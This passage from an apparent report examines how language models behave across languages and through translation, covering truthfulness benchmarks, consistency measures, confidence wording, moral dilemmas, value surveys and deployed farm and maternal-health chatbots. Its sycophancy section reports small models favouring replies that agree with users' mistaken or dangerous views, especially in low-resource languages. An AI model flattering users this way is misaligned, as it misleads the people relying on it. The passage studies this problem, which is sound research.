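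A service could catch some of the other errors before the person sees them. *CultureGuard* (2025) describes a check for translated training data that translates each text back into English and uses an English filter to see whether the safety label has changed. A service could check translated answers in the same way, to see whether a refusal is still a refusal. This would probably catch an offer to forge the letter, but it would miss the wrong helpline and might miss the softened warning. The extra translation would also delay replies that already take several seconds. A filter that reads only the model's English answer would be faster, but it would miss every error the output translator makes.

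## Tests of truthfulness and expressed confidence

Users need answers to be true, and they need to know how far to trust them. Researchers test truthfulness with questions that have known answers. They test confidence by comparing how sure an answer sounds with how often such answers are right. They also check whether a model gives the same answer in every language, but this consistency is easy to confuse with accuracy. Most of these studies test direct use or something close to it.

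### TruthfulQA in five languages

TruthfulQA, the test of popular misconceptions, has 817 English questions, such as what happens if you cut an earthworm in half. For *Truth Knows No Language*, Calvo Figueras, Sagarzazu and colleagues (2025) had professionals translate it into Basque, Catalan, Galician and Spanish, and gave all five versions to 12 open models. Six were base models, trained only to predict text, and six were instruct models, also trained to follow instructions as chatbots do. A judge model classified each answer as truthful or not. Its agreement with human labels, measured by kappa, was 0.60 in Basque and between 0.70 and 0.75 in the other four languages.

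The table shows the percentage of truthful answers from three of the instruct models and the average for all six.

| Model | English | Spanish | Catalan | Galician | Basque |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 84.0 | 82.4 | 78.0 | 77.8 | 73.1 |
| Llama 3 70B | 75.9 | 71.7 | 69.2 | 68.7 | 51.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.0 | 66.2 | 61.2 | 55.6 | 40.6 |
| Average of six | 76.5 | 72.2 | 69.1 | 67.1 | 55.1 |

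The paper calls the differences between languages smaller than expected. That is fair for Spanish, which scored 4.3 points below English, but Basque scored 21.4 points below. The Basque gap was 10.9 points for the best model and 30.4 for Llama 3.1 8B. All these models date from 2024, so newer ones may do better in Basque.

The scoring method also affects the results. In the multiple-choice version, which measures the probability the model assigns to each listed answer, the averages for English, Spanish, Catalan and Galician were all between 57 and 59. Only Basque was clearly lower, at 51.7. The multiple-choice scores also agreed less well with human judgments of the models' written answers.

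Base models even seemed more truthful in Galician (54.1%) than in English (46.3%). TruthfulQA counts "I have no comment" as truthful, and the base models gave far more such answers in Galician. Only 81.6% of their Galician answers were informative, compared with 94.0% in English, so truthfulness scores should be reported alongside the share of informative answers.

### Is machine translation good enough for the test?

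Calvo Figueras and colleagues also had Claude 3.5 Sonnet translate the questions. With these translations, the instruct models' average fell from 72.2% to 71.3% in Spanish, rose from 55.1% to 56.1% in Basque, and changed by 0.2 points in Catalan and Galician. None of the differences was statistically significant, and the researchers conclude that machine translation is a workable way to extend truthfulness tests to more languages.

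The paper's figures also allow a rough equivalence test. On average, changing the translation changed the labels of about 100 of the 817 answers (12%). At that rate, the 90% interval for one model in one language extends about 2 points either side of the difference. The largest of the 24 differences was 2.8 points, for Llama 3 8B in Catalan. All 24 comparisons would therefore pass with a margin of 5 points, but only about half would pass with a margin of 3.

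The conclusion holds for average scores in these four languages if a 5-point margin is acceptable, but not for individual questions, since about one in eight got a different verdict. In many cases a synonym was enough to turn a truthful answer into an untruthful one, or the reverse, though some of these changes may be noise.

The result also depends on the translation system. Calvo Figueras and colleagues warn that one this good may not exist for every language, and that more complex texts may be harder to translate. The EU20 audit found many apparent errors in DeepL's translations of the same test.

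The experiment also does not show that a translated service would be truthful. In such a service the model would work in English, where the instruct models averaged 76.5%, compared with 55.1% in Basque. That could be a large improvement for Basque speakers, but it depends on translating their questions into English and the answers back into Basque, which the experiment did not test.

### Questions tied to a place or a time

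An earlier analysis classed 288 of the 817 questions as universal, such as why chameleons change colour. The other 529 depend on a place or a time, such as what it is illegal to do to a flag in the United States. All the instruct models did much better on the universal questions, and some came close to 90%.

There are several likely reasons. Models were probably trained on little Basque text about American flag law. The test's answer key also stays fixed when laws change. And the translators kept the American setting so that the questions would be the same in every language, which makes the results comparable but the questions less like those people ask. For example, someone in Bilbao asking about flag law probably has Spanish law in mind.

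Misconceptions also vary between cultures. The translators rendered "What are the benefits of eating an apple a day?" literally, but it mainly traps people who know the English proverb. The translated test can therefore contain traps that don't work in Basque while missing false beliefs that Basque speakers hold. Questions tied to a particular place are also hard in English, so the change of language doesn't fully explain a low score on them in Basque.

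### Equal accuracy, different answers

Suppose a model answers 100 farming questions in English and in Swahili and gets 60 right in each language. Its accuracy is identical, but these invented results show how little the two sets of answers could have in common:

| | Right in Swahili | Wrong in Swahili |
|---|---|---|
| Right in English | 30 | 30 |
| Wrong in English | 30 | 10 |

Suppose also that the model gives the same wrong answer in both languages to four of the last ten questions. Researchers could describe its consistency in at least three ways:

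| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Identical answers, right or wrong | (30 + 4) ÷ 100 | 34% |
| Right in both, out of those right in either | 30 ÷ 90 | 33% |
| Still right in Swahili, out of those right in English | 30 ÷ 60 | 50% |

*MuBench* (2025), a benchmark in 61 languages, uses the first measure. The second is a Jaccard index, and *On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency* (2025) computes a measure of this kind for all 136 pairs of 17 languages. *Fair Fact-Checking* (2026) uses the third.

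The first measure rewards a model for repeating a mistake across languages. *MuBench* treats this consistency as a useful sign that the model handles languages in a shared way. On one of its tasks, GPT-4o was less accurate than several open models but about as consistent or more so. But getting the same wrong planting date in two languages doesn't help a farmer, and *Fair Fact-Checking* uses a one-way measure to avoid rewarding repeated errors.

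The one-way measure leaves out the 30 questions that the model got right only in Swahili. They matter to a developer considering translating everything into English first. With perfect translation, users would gain the 30 answers right only in English and lose the 30 right only in Swahili, so 60 answers would change between right and wrong but accuracy would stay at 60%.

Accuracy also limits how far the answers can diverge. If a model is 60% accurate in each language, it could answer 20 to 60 of 100 questions correctly in both. At 95%, it must answer at least 90 correctly in both. A model can therefore become more consistent by becoming more accurate. *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (2026) proposes a test to separate the two by comparing how often answers agree among pairs with the same number of correct answers. Anthropic's Global-MMLU scores for Swahili are ratios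 of two accuracies, so they don't show how many questions a model got right in only one language.

*Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs* (2026) sampled 20 answers to each question from four open models released in 2025, including Llama 4 Maverick, and compared the spread of answers between languages. This allows for ordinary variation in a model's answers, but the paper still found the models' factual behaviour systematically unstable across languages. The method converts every answer into English before the comparison, so conversion errors could account for some of the instability.

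*PolyFact* (2026) tests the same facts in 12 languages, including Swahili and Bengali, so harder questions can't explain differences between languages. But a wrong answer in Swahili could still mean either that the model lacks the fact or that it has the fact and fails to use it. To tell these apart, *Fair Fact-Checking* trains a simple classifier to separate true claims from false ones using the model's internal activations. If the classifier does better than the model's own answers, the activations contained information that the model didn't use. In that case, translating the question into English is more likely to help.

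### Agreeing with the user

A model can also be sycophantic, meaning that it agrees with a user's mistaken belief even though it can give the right answer. If the farmer writes that she is sure wood ash cures bean rust, a sycophantic model agrees with her.

Shah, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure*, tested six open models with 7 to 24 billion parameters in 38 languages. The prompts expressed opinions on 33 topics, from entertainment to illegal activities. The models didn't write replies. For each prompt x, the researchers supplied one reply that agreed with the user and one that disagreed or declined, and calculated how probable the model found each reply y, averaged over its N tokens:

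S(x, y) = (1 ÷ N) × [log P(t₁ | x) + … + log P(t_N | x, t₁, …, t_N₋₁)]

The model counted as sycophantic if the agreeing reply scored higher. The table shows how often that happened in 19 languages with plenty of text, 14 with less, and five, including Khmer, Lao and Burmese, that are almost absent from instruction training.

| Model | Plenty of text | Less text | Almost absent |
|---|---|---|---|
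| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.1% | 31.5% | 35.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 26.3% | 42.5% | 45.2% |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 37.3% | 46.6% | 55.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 28.0% | 52.8% | 57.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 26.0% | 26.9% | 39.2% |
| Sarvam-M | 20.5% | 19.5% | 56.8% |

Shah and colleagues interpret the rise as a collapse of safety training, but much of it fits a simpler explanation, that the models were guessing. A model that understood neither reply would prefer the agreeing one about half the time, and the average for the last group is 48%. The gap was also about the same for harmless and dangerous topics, as it would be if the models were guessing. Guessing alone can't explain why several models agreed with dangerous prompts more than 70% of the time in languages such as Khmer and Lao, but a preference for the wording of the supplied replies might.

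The study also links sycophancy to the number of tokens a model needs per word, and calls part of this evidence causal. But languages that need many tokens per word also tend to have little training text, so the data can't separate the two effects. Sarvam-M, a model built for Indian languages, was no more sycophantic in the middle group, which includes Hindi and Tamil, than in the languages with the most text, so models aren't inevitably more sycophantic in languages with less text.

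These are small models choosing between fixed replies, so the percentages don't predict how often a leading chatbot would give in to the farmer. Translating the input into English would probably help the weaker models. It could also add pressure to agree if the translator left out "nadhani" ("I think"), because a tentative opinion would then reach the model as a firm one.

### How sure the answers sound

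Confidence is calibrated when it matches accuracy: answers given with 70% confidence are right about 70% of the time. Most people judge confidence from words rather than percentages. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) tested whether more confidently worded answers were more often correct in English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin. They gave GPT-4o and two Llama models 7,494 exam questions in each language and asked them to include a phrase such as "I think" or "I'm certain". Native or advanced speakers rated how certain GPT-4o's phrases sounded.

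GPT-4o followed each language's habits in expressing confidence. In Japanese, 59% of the phrases it used to convey confidence were weak ones such as "I think", while in Mandarin 80% expressed strong certainty, compared with 42% in English. When it sounded certain, it was wrong 11% of the time in English, 15% to 16% in French, German and Japanese, and 18% in Mandarin. Its overall accuracy was also 3 to 5 points lower in the other four languages than in English, which may explain much of the difference in these error rates.

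The Llama figures look far worse, but some are hard to believe. Llama 3.1 8B got 77% of its confident German answers wrong. Its accuracy in German was 23%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so something other than poor calibration probably went wrong in that test.

Rathi and colleagues then asked bilingual people, 45 for each language paired with English, whether they would rely on an answer to a hard geography question or look it up. They saw only the opening words, such as "I think it's…". Multiplying how often people relied on confident wording by how often it was wrong gives a rough risk of being misled. For GPT-4o:

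| | English | French | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident answers that were wrong | 11.3% | 16.0% | 15.4% | 14.9% |
| People relied on confident wording | 66.3% | 54.5% | 61.9% | 78.9% |
| Risk of relying on a wrong answer | 7.5% | 8.7% | 9.6% | 11.7% |

The two rates come from different questions, and multiplying them assumes that people rely equally on right and wrong answers. But the study also found that the same people relied more on hedged answers in Japanese than in English. Hedges seem to be weaker warnings in Japanese because they are so common. A translator could preserve every "I think" in an answer and still leave a Japanese reader more confident in it than an English reader.

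A model can also express uncertainty in one language but not in another. Asked who wrote "You cannot find peace by avoiding life", Gemma 2 27B replied in English that people often attribute the line to Virginia Woolf but that there is no definitive proof. In Spanish it attributed the quotation to Woolf without a caveat, and in Basque it credited the psychologist Abraham Maslow. In this case, a good translation of the English answer would have served Spanish and Basque speakers better than the answers the model gave in their languages.

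### What translation does to "probably"

Human translators make serious mistakes with words that express probability. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) assigns fixed numerical ranges to terms such as "likely". Harris, Corner and colleagues (2013), in *Lost in translation?*, found that the Chinese version of the IPCC's 2007 report used a word meaning "impossible" for "unlikely". About half of the 84 Chinese students they tested took the word to mean a probability of zero.

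Even when a translation was accepted, readers gave it a different probability from the original word. The IPCC uses "likely" for a probability above 66%, and English speakers in an older study, cited in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026), interpreted it as 72% on average. Chinese students gave the Chinese word a median of 50%, as did people whom Harris and colleagues approached in a park in Jinan. Translation can therefore make a forecast sound less certain as well as more certain.

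There is little direct evidence on machine translation. Bellés-Calvera and Caro Quintana (2022), in *Is academic discourse accurate when supported by machine translation?*, ran transcripts of two university seminars in Spanish, English and Catalan through Google Translate and DeepL. The systems correctly translated about 95% of 194 hedges and 97% of 89 words that add emphasis. In one failure, a student had said "no lo tengo muy claro", roughly "I'm not really sure about it". Google Translate wrote "I'm not very clear about it", which could suggest that the student was explaining badly, and DeepL wrote "I don't have it very clear".

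A 5% error rate adds up when an answer contains several hedges. If each of five hedges has an independent 95% chance of surviving translation, all five survive only 77% of the time. The language pairs were also well-resourced, apart from Catalan, and the systems are now four years old.

*ACES* (2022) includes items that test whether translation metrics penalize a translation that loses the original's uncertainty. In one, a German sentence says that a freedom "könnte" ("could") end, and a good metric should score "this freedom could end" higher than "this freedom will end".

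Evidence on whether translation errors make text sound more or less certain is indirect. Liu, Yin and Cheung (2024), in *Interactional metadiscourse in translated and non-translated medical research article abstracts*, compared 1,000 English abstracts translated from Chinese with 1,000 from leading English-language journals. The translations had fewer hedges (5.6 per 1,000 words against 10.2) and more words expressing certainty (10.2 against 8.1). But the two sets covered different studies, and the Chinese originals may have been just as assertive as their translations.

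In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested five language models on rewriting English sentences, which, like translation, should preserve meaning. Most of the models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise the certainty as to lower it. When Claude Haiku 4.5 paraphrased sentences from radiology reports, it raised the certainty in 20% of them after one round and 40% after five. Asking the models to preserve certainty reduced the problem but did not eliminate it, and always choosing the most probable next token made it worse.

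Another model, GPT-5.4-mini, made these judgments. People agreed only weakly about which of two sentences sounded more certain, and the model's judgments matched their average better than a typical person's did. If the same bias carries over to translation, a service that translates with a language model will overstate forecasts more often than it understates them, though nobody has shown this for Swahili.

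### Who was dishonest?

Suppose the forecast gives a 70% chance of rain, and the model writes, "Rain is likely on Tuesday." The translator produces "Mvua itanyesha Jumanne" ("It will rain on Tuesday") instead of something like "Kuna uwezekano mkubwa wa mvua kunyesha Jumanne" ("There is a high chance of rain on Tuesday"). If the forecasts are reliable, three in ten such Tuesdays will be dry. The English answer correctly allows for this, but the Swahili answer will be false on each of those days, and a farmer who plants because she trusts it may lose her seed.

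The model was honest, because its confidence matched its evidence. The dedicated translation system has no view about the weather, so it made an error rather than a false claim of its own. But the farmer still received a promise that nobody had grounds to make. The service's operator chose the translator and presented the result as advice, so any failure of honesty was the operator's.

The first time the translator drops a hedge, the operator can fairly say that an unforeseen mistake isn't a lie. That defense is much less convincing if the operator knows about the problem and still presents the forecasts as reliable. If the farmer added the translator herself without the developer's knowledge, the company that supplies it is mainly responsible for disclosing how often it mistranslates hedges.

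A developer can reduce the risk in either case by having the model state the probability as a number. Harris and colleagues recommend using more numbers in climate reports for a similar reason. "A 70% chance of rain on Tuesday" depends less on how a language expresses likelihood, and a program can easily check that the 70 appears in the Swahili translation.

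## Moral dilemmas and value surveys in several languages

A value judgment rarely contains anything as easy to check as the number in a forecast, so researchers give a model the same dilemmas or survey questions in several languages and compare its answers. Most of these tests approximate direct use. The answers often differ, but translation may have changed the question, so the differences don't prove that the model holds different values in each language.

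### Trolley problems in 107 languages

*Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems* (Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2024) tests 19 models on whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. The scenario comes from the Moral Machine, an experiment that collected about 40 million answers from people around the world. The researchers wrote 460 English versions that varied the characters' age, gender, fitness, social status, species and number, then used Google Translate to extend the set to 107 languages. They gave every model each dilemma twice, once with each group listed first.

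The researchers calculated six preferences for each language, such as how often a model spared the young over the old. The standard deviation across languages ranged from 14.7 for Phi-3.5 MoE to 24.7 for Gemma 2 9B, apparently in percentage points. In most languages, Llama 3.1 70B always spared people over animals, but it did not always do so in a group of languages that included Georgian and Filipino.

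Jin and colleagues also measured how far each model's preferences (p) were from those of people (h):

distance = √[(p₁ − h₁)² + … + (p₆ − h₆)²]

The distance can range from 0 to 2.45. Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.38 in Chinese, 0.58 in English and 0.68 in Spanish, so English wasn't the closest match. For most models, the distance had no clear link to how many speakers a language has. Jin and colleagues conclude that models do no worse in low-resource languages, but the number of speakers is a poor guide to how much text a language has.

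*Ethical Reasoning and Moral Value Alignment of LLMs Depend on the Language* (Agarwal, Tanmay and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4, ChatGPT and Llama 2 70B on only four dilemmas, including whether a man called Heinz should steal a drug. The languages were English, Spanish, Russian, Chinese, Hindi, Arabic and Swahili. In one dilemma, GPT-4's verdict in most of the other languages was the opposite of its verdict in English. ChatGPT's verdicts in Hindi and English conflicted on all four dilemmas.

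The researchers then told the models which value to put first, such as loyalty to a friend over professional impartiality. GPT-4 reached the verdict that fitted the instruction 93.3% of the time in English, 71.5% in Swahili and 62.7% in Hindi. Some of the variation between languages may therefore reflect differences in ability, such as misunderstanding a dilemma in Hindi, rather than different moral views.

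### The language of the story and the language of the reasoning

A writer on Reddit describes wealthy parents who won't support their son's pregnant girlfriend unless she takes a paternity test. A model condemned the parents when it judged the story in English but supported them when it judged a Chinese translation. In *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language*, Li, Kang and De Bie (2026) tested whether such reversals come from the language the model reads or the language it reasons in.

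The study used 847 English dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and 1,048 dilemmas adapted from a Chinese benchmark. Language models translated each set into the other language. Nine models then judged the dilemmas in all four combinations of story language and reasoning language, such as an English story with Chinese reasoning.

On the Reddit dilemmas, changing the reasoning language moved the share of writers a model blamed by an average of 7.16 percentage points, while changing the story's language moved it by 3.46. The results were almost the same on the Chinese dilemmas, at 6.88 and 3.34 points. Models blamed writers less often when both story and reasoning were in Chinese than when both were in English (95% interval for the difference: 1.1 to 10.6 points).

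These are net changes, and counting flipped verdicts gives a different result. On the Reddit dilemmas, changing the story's language flipped about as many verdicts as changing the reasoning language. On the Chinese dilemmas, changing the story's language flipped more verdicts for seven of the nine models. Many of those flips must have cancelled each other out. A translator could therefore reverse the advice many users receive while leaving a model's overall severity almost unchanged.

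The Chinese dilemmas are especially relevant to translated use because, as in input translation, a machine translated Chinese text into English before the model read it. However, Li and colleagues ran each condition only once, so they have no noise floor to compare the flips with. The effect of reasoning language also has several possible causes. The models wrote much less when they reasoned in Chinese, and the instruction to think like "a native Chinese speaker" may have made them role-play.

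The models were more forgiving in Chinese but mostly kept the same priorities. Li and colleagues estimated how strongly considerations such as care and loyalty affected each model's verdicts, and the rankings of these considerations correlated at 0.88 on average between conditions.

In *One Model, Many Morals*, Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025) compared the judgments of 13 open models with those of people in six languages. On UniMoral, where speakers of each language supplied the correct answers, the models' average F1 score was 0.75 in English, 0.62 in Chinese, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi. They conclude that neither translation nor English-speaking annotators can explain why the models do better in English.

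The conclusion does not rule out other explanations. If Hindi speakers disagreed more among themselves, their majority verdict would be harder to predict. Guessing between two equally common answers would score about 0.5, so a score of 0.32 suggests an additional problem, such as answers in the wrong format.

### Surveys and ordinary conversations

The World Values Survey has asked people in dozens of countries about their values since 1981. *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity* (Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli, 2026) tests GPT-4o mini on questions from this survey and the similar European Values Study. Ten times in each language, the model rated how justifiable acts such as divorce and tax evasion are, on a scale from 1 (never) to 10 (always).

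The model's answers varied by language but often did not match the values of that language's speakers. They were closest to public opinion in English-speaking and western European countries. The model's answers were almost uniformly against bribery and tax evasion, while people's answers varied more between countries. On abortion, homosexuality and related subjects, the model's answers clustered around the range found in Western countries.

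In *Clash of Languages*, Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026) had 11 models write supporting, opposing and neutral passages on 14 political topics in 16 languages. A classifier then placed each neutral passage on a scale between the same model's supporting and opposing passages. Language accounted for 62% of the systematic variation in positions on this scale, and the choice of model for 12%.

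Language explained 62% of the systematic variation but only about 7% of the total (0.62 × 0.12), because the systematic part was just 12% of all the variation. The other 88% came from differences between passages by the same model on the same topic and in the same language, mostly because the prompts were worded differently. No language leaned the same way on every topic, so a developer couldn't correct the differences with one adjustment per language.

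Anthropic studied Claude using real conversations rather than artificial questions. The researchers reduced 339 values to four scales, each running between two groups of values that Claude tends not to express together. Besides the differences in warmth and accuracy, Claude deferred to users most in Arabic and was most cautious in English. It was most willing to admit mistakes in Dutch and leaned most towards polished, confident answers in Indonesian.

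The Decoder points out that the four scales capture only about 15% of the variation that remains after the statistical controls. They describe broad tendencies and can't predict what Claude will tell a particular person. If the bean farmer writes through a translating keyboard, her conversation counts as English, and Claude would probably respond in the more cautious way it does in English.

### How a difference can arise without a change of values

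Translating one word differently can change a moral question. Suppose the farmer asks, "Do I have a duty to stay with my father?" The Swahili noun "wajibu" means duty, but a translator might use "ninalazimika", which can mean "I am forced". A model could consistently hold that she has a duty and that nobody is forcing her. "Fair" causes a similar problem, because the Swahili "haki" can mean fairness, justice or a right. She may have a right to take the job even if leaving is unfair to a sister who would have to do all the caring.

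Translation can also shift the meaning of an answer scale. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) used a questionnaire in which 3 means that a statement "moderately describes me" and 4 that it "describes me fairly well". A French translator might render "fairly well" as "assez bien", which can mean "quite well" or "well enough". If this led a model to choose 3 instead of 4 on half the questions, its average would fall by half a point with no change in its value judgments.

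The order of the options alone can change the verdict. Agarwal and colleagues tried all six orders of "should", "shouldn't" and "can't decide", five times each, with randomness set to zero. The 30 answers were not unanimous in 41 of 84 combinations of model, dilemma and language. In 34 of those 41, the number of majority answers was a multiple of five, such as 20 out of 30, as would happen if each order gave the same answer all five times but some orders gave different answers from others. Researchers who used only one order could easily mistake this effect for an effect of language.

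Ordinary variation between runs can also be large. Suppose a model's answers on a 10-point scale have a standard deviation of 2, and a researcher averages ten answers in each language. The standard error of the difference is:

√(2² ÷ 10 + 2² ÷ 10) = 0.89

Chance alone would then produce a gap of more than 1.75 points about one time in 20. A survey with many questions and dozens of languages would contain many such gaps.

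Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, compared this kind of noise with the differences between 12 models on ten survey questions:

noise ratio = (variation between runs + variation between prompt wordings) ÷ variation between models

The ratio exceeded 1 in 49 of 117 valid pairs of model and question. The researchers also placed the models on a map that arranges countries by their survey answers. Making the prompt friendlier or more combative, without changing its language, moved one model by 2.4 units, comparable to the distance between some countries.

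Models' judgments on moral dilemmas are similarly unstable. When Jin and colleagues paraphrased their dilemmas for two Llama models in 14 languages, at least four of five paraphrases produced the same choice in only 75.9% of cases. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) reports that adding emotional but irrelevant material shifted judgments by 30% or more in some cases. Researchers should therefore check how often rewording a dilemma in the same language changes the judgment before attributing a change to language.

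### Team translation

Survey researchers faced these problems long before chatbots. *Measurement instruments in international surveys* (Behr, Braun and Dorer, 2016) describes comparability, or equivalence, as the principle that shapes cross-national surveys. To achieve it, many surveys use TRAPD (translation, review, adjudication, pretesting and documentation).

The European Values Study's *The TRAPD method for survey translation* describes a process in which at least two translators produce separate drafts. The translators and a reviewer compare the drafts and agree on one version, which an adjudicator checks against the original questionnaire. The team tests the approved version on people before the main survey and records its decisions.

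For the farmer's question, one translator might write "wajibu" and the other "ninalazimika". The reviewer would then notice that the first means duty and the second compulsion. In the pretest, Swahili speakers could explain the question in their own words, which would show whether they thought it was about being forced. Back-translation could miss the problem, since both Swahili words can become "obliged" in English.

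Researchers can use official survey translations to test models, but they often alter the questions, and each change needs as much care as the original translation. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) used the official World Values Survey translations in Chinese, Arabic and Spanish, but turned rating scales into separate options and replaced references to particular countries with general phrases.

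### Measurement invariance

Even a careful translation may work differently from the original, so survey researchers also test for measurement invariance. This means that a questionnaire measures the same thing in the same way in every group. A simple model of one answer is:

answer = starting point + slope × strength of the value + noise

The slope is how much the answer changes as a person holds the value more strongly. Researchers test three levels of invariance, each stricter than the last.

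| Level | What must be the same in both languages | What researchers can then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which questions belong together as signs of one value | Whether the value has a similar structure |
| Metric | The slopes as well | How the value relates to other things, such as age |
| Scalar | The starting points as well | Average scores |

Suppose English and Swahili speakers care equally about family duty, with a strength of 3, and the slope is 2 in both languages. The starting point is 1 in English but 2 in Swahili, because the Swahili wording makes agreement sound milder. The average answer will be 1 + 2 × 3 = 7 in English and 2 + 2 × 3 = 8 in Swahili. The question has metric invariance but not scalar invariance, and anyone who compared the averages would wrongly conclude that Swahili speakers value family duty more.

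Established surveys don't always measure values in the same way across countries. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) cites a finding by Alemán and Woods that the World Values Survey's main value scales lack configural and metric invariance outside advanced post-industrial democracies. A shorter questionnaire based on Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic values did better. When a model seems to misrepresent a country's values, the human survey may therefore be part of the reason.

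These tests are difficult to apply to a chatbot because they need many respondents, and a hundred answers from one model still come from one respondent. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) avoided this problem in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* by testing about 100 models on translated maths and general knowledge questions. They traced much of the instability between languages to particular questions that became easier or harder in translation. Science questions kept their relative difficulty better than questions on other subjects. Questions about duty or fairness depend more on culture than science questions do, so they may be even less stable.

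### People in a foreign language

People also judge dilemmas differently depending on the language. Agarwal and colleagues summarise research on the foreign-language effect, in which people tend to make more practical, utilitarian choices when they read in a foreign language. The usual explanation is that a foreign language provokes less emotion. The effect seems to weaken as people become more proficient and comfortable in the language.

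The parallel Li and colleagues draw between the models' leniency in Chinese and the foreign-language effect in humans is loose. The human effect depends on which language is foreign to the person, and a model has no native language in that sense. Forgiving someone's behaviour also differs from accepting harm to one person to help several others.

The effect shows that a difference between languages need not be a defect unique to AI. It may also influence how people use translated advice. If advised to leave her father, the farmer might react less strongly in English than in Swahili, even if the translation were perfect.

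### Three explanations for one difference

Suppose the farmer asks about the job in Nairobi and is told to go when she asks in English, but to stay when she asks in Swahili. The model may really weigh independence and family duty differently in the two languages. Or the translation may have changed the meaning of "duty" or "fair", so that the model answered two different questions. In a translated service, the model may also have given the same verdict both times, and the output translator may have reversed one of them.

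None of the dilemma and survey studies described here tests the translation of a model's answers, so they can't detect when translation reverses a verdict. They differ in how well they can distinguish a change in the model's view from a change in the question's meaning.

| Study | Safeguard against a changed question | Remaining difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | Online workers rated translations in 44 languages | Each dilemma had only one translation |
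| Agarwal and colleagues | The researchers inspected back-translations | Some distinctions disappear in back-translation |
| Li and colleagues | They repeated the experiment with Google Translate | Different translators can make the same mistake |
| Farid and colleagues | UniMoral has answers from speakers of each language | Agreement among those speakers may vary |
| Vicario and colleagues | They used the surveys' own translations | ChatGPT translated the instructions and added scale labels |
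| Amayuelas and colleagues | Other models checked 1,770 translated phrases | All 11 models read the same phrases |
| Anthropic | Users wrote their own messages | People asked different things in different languages |

Li and colleagues provide the best evidence that something besides translation matters. With Google Translate, changing the reasoning language still moved the blame rate about twice as much as changing the story's language. They also varied the reasoning language while the model read the same story text, so a mistranslated story can't explain those flips.

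The pattern Amayuelas and colleagues found is harder to interpret. The average of ten models predicted the eleventh fairly well, which suggests a shared cause. That cause could be the languages themselves, but a slanted translation of a phrase such as "environmental policies" would also push every model in the same direction. The researchers acknowledge that only a second, independent translation could distinguish between these explanations.

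Researchers could also give the English and Swahili versions of a dilemma to bilingual people. If their answers differ too, the wording is suspect. The foreign-language effect complicates this check, so the group would need to include both native English speakers and native Swahili speakers.

### One set of values or several

People disagree about whether a model should express the same values in every language or adapt them to local ones, and this affects how they read all these results. Those who want one set of values consider every reversed verdict a fault, and Li and colleagues add that users don't know the verdict has been reversed.

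People who favour local variation would worry more about a model that gave the same answer in every language. Vicario and colleagues warn that a model whose moral judgments differ from those of a population could influence public opinion there. A model with identical preferences in all 107 languages studied by Jin and colleagues would look consistent, but its preferences would be far from those of people in some countries.

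Current models are likely to disappoint both groups. Their verdicts change with language, but the changes correspond poorly to local values. Farid and colleagues found only sparse and inconsistent links between models' decisions and the values of people who speak each language. Amayuelas and colleagues found that the match with cultural values was no better than chance. A supporter of local variation could therefore still object to the current differences between languages.

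Agarwal and colleagues favour having the model apply values that its users state themselves. The farmer could say that caring for her father matters more to her than a higher income. GPT-4 followed such instructions much better in English than in Swahili. Translating her message into English might therefore have helped, as long as the translation didn't present her sense of duty as something she was forced to do.

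## Field studies and official practice

People who use translated chatbots have accents, misspell words and leave sentences unfinished, but most experiments use clean prompts. Several of these chatbots already operate in India and Kenya. Their operators have published more about how many people use them than about whether refusals and warnings reach users intact.

### Chatbots in service

Some Indian services rely on Bhashini, the government's shared language platform. One is Jugalbandi, a WhatsApp assistant that helps villagers find government schemes. According to the Indian newspaper Telangana Today, software transcribes a spoken message, a Bhashini model translates it into English, and an OpenAI model looks up the relevant scheme.

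Kisan e-Mitra is a chatbot that answers questions about PM-Kisan, a programme that pays farmers. According to Apolitical, a network for public servants, it uses Bhashini for translation and speech, and can tell a farmer whether a payment has gone through. Wadhwani AI's *AI grievance redressal for PM-Kisan beneficiaries nationwide* reports that the chatbot works in 11 languages and has resolved over 3 million grievances for more than 290,000 farmers. That is about ten per farmer, so the figure may count questions answered rather than complaints settled. There appears to be no published evaluation of the chatbot's accuracy, honesty or refusals.

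The farm services in Kenya and Bihar surveyed more than 800 of the farmers who use them, according to Collis and colleagues. The average net promoter score, the share of enthusiastic users minus the share of critics, was 60, compared with a global benchmark of 46 for digital farm services. About a third of the farmers said the information was not easy to understand, and those with less schooling were more likely to say so. Thirty percent of the sample had a degree or similar qualification, so this difficulty may be more common among farmers in general.

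A satisfaction survey can't detect a mistranslation that the user doesn't notice. If the translator dropped "probably" from a forecast, the bean farmer might rate the service more highly because the answer sounded more certain.

### A maternal health service in three languages

A WhatsApp assistant for pregnant women and new mothers in India has been tested much more closely. *MATRI* (Jha, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes how it handles questions in English, Hindi and Assamese. The assistant searches its medical documents using the woman's original words, so that translation can't change what the search finds. A safety check looks for dangerous symptoms in an English version of her message. If it finds any, the assistant sends advice that experts wrote in advance instead of an answer written by the model.

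To test the whole safety system, experts wrote 150 patient profiles and rated the urgency of each. The researchers then tested the service with messages based on these profiles in all three languages, 450 in total. The service told women to seek care in 239 of the 270 cases that needed it (88.5%) and raised a false alarm in 24 of the other 180. The published percentages imply that 45 cases in each language were immediate emergencies.

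| Language | Immediate emergencies | Missed completely | Recognised, but as less urgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 45 | 0 | 5 |
| Hindi | 45 | 1 | 6 |
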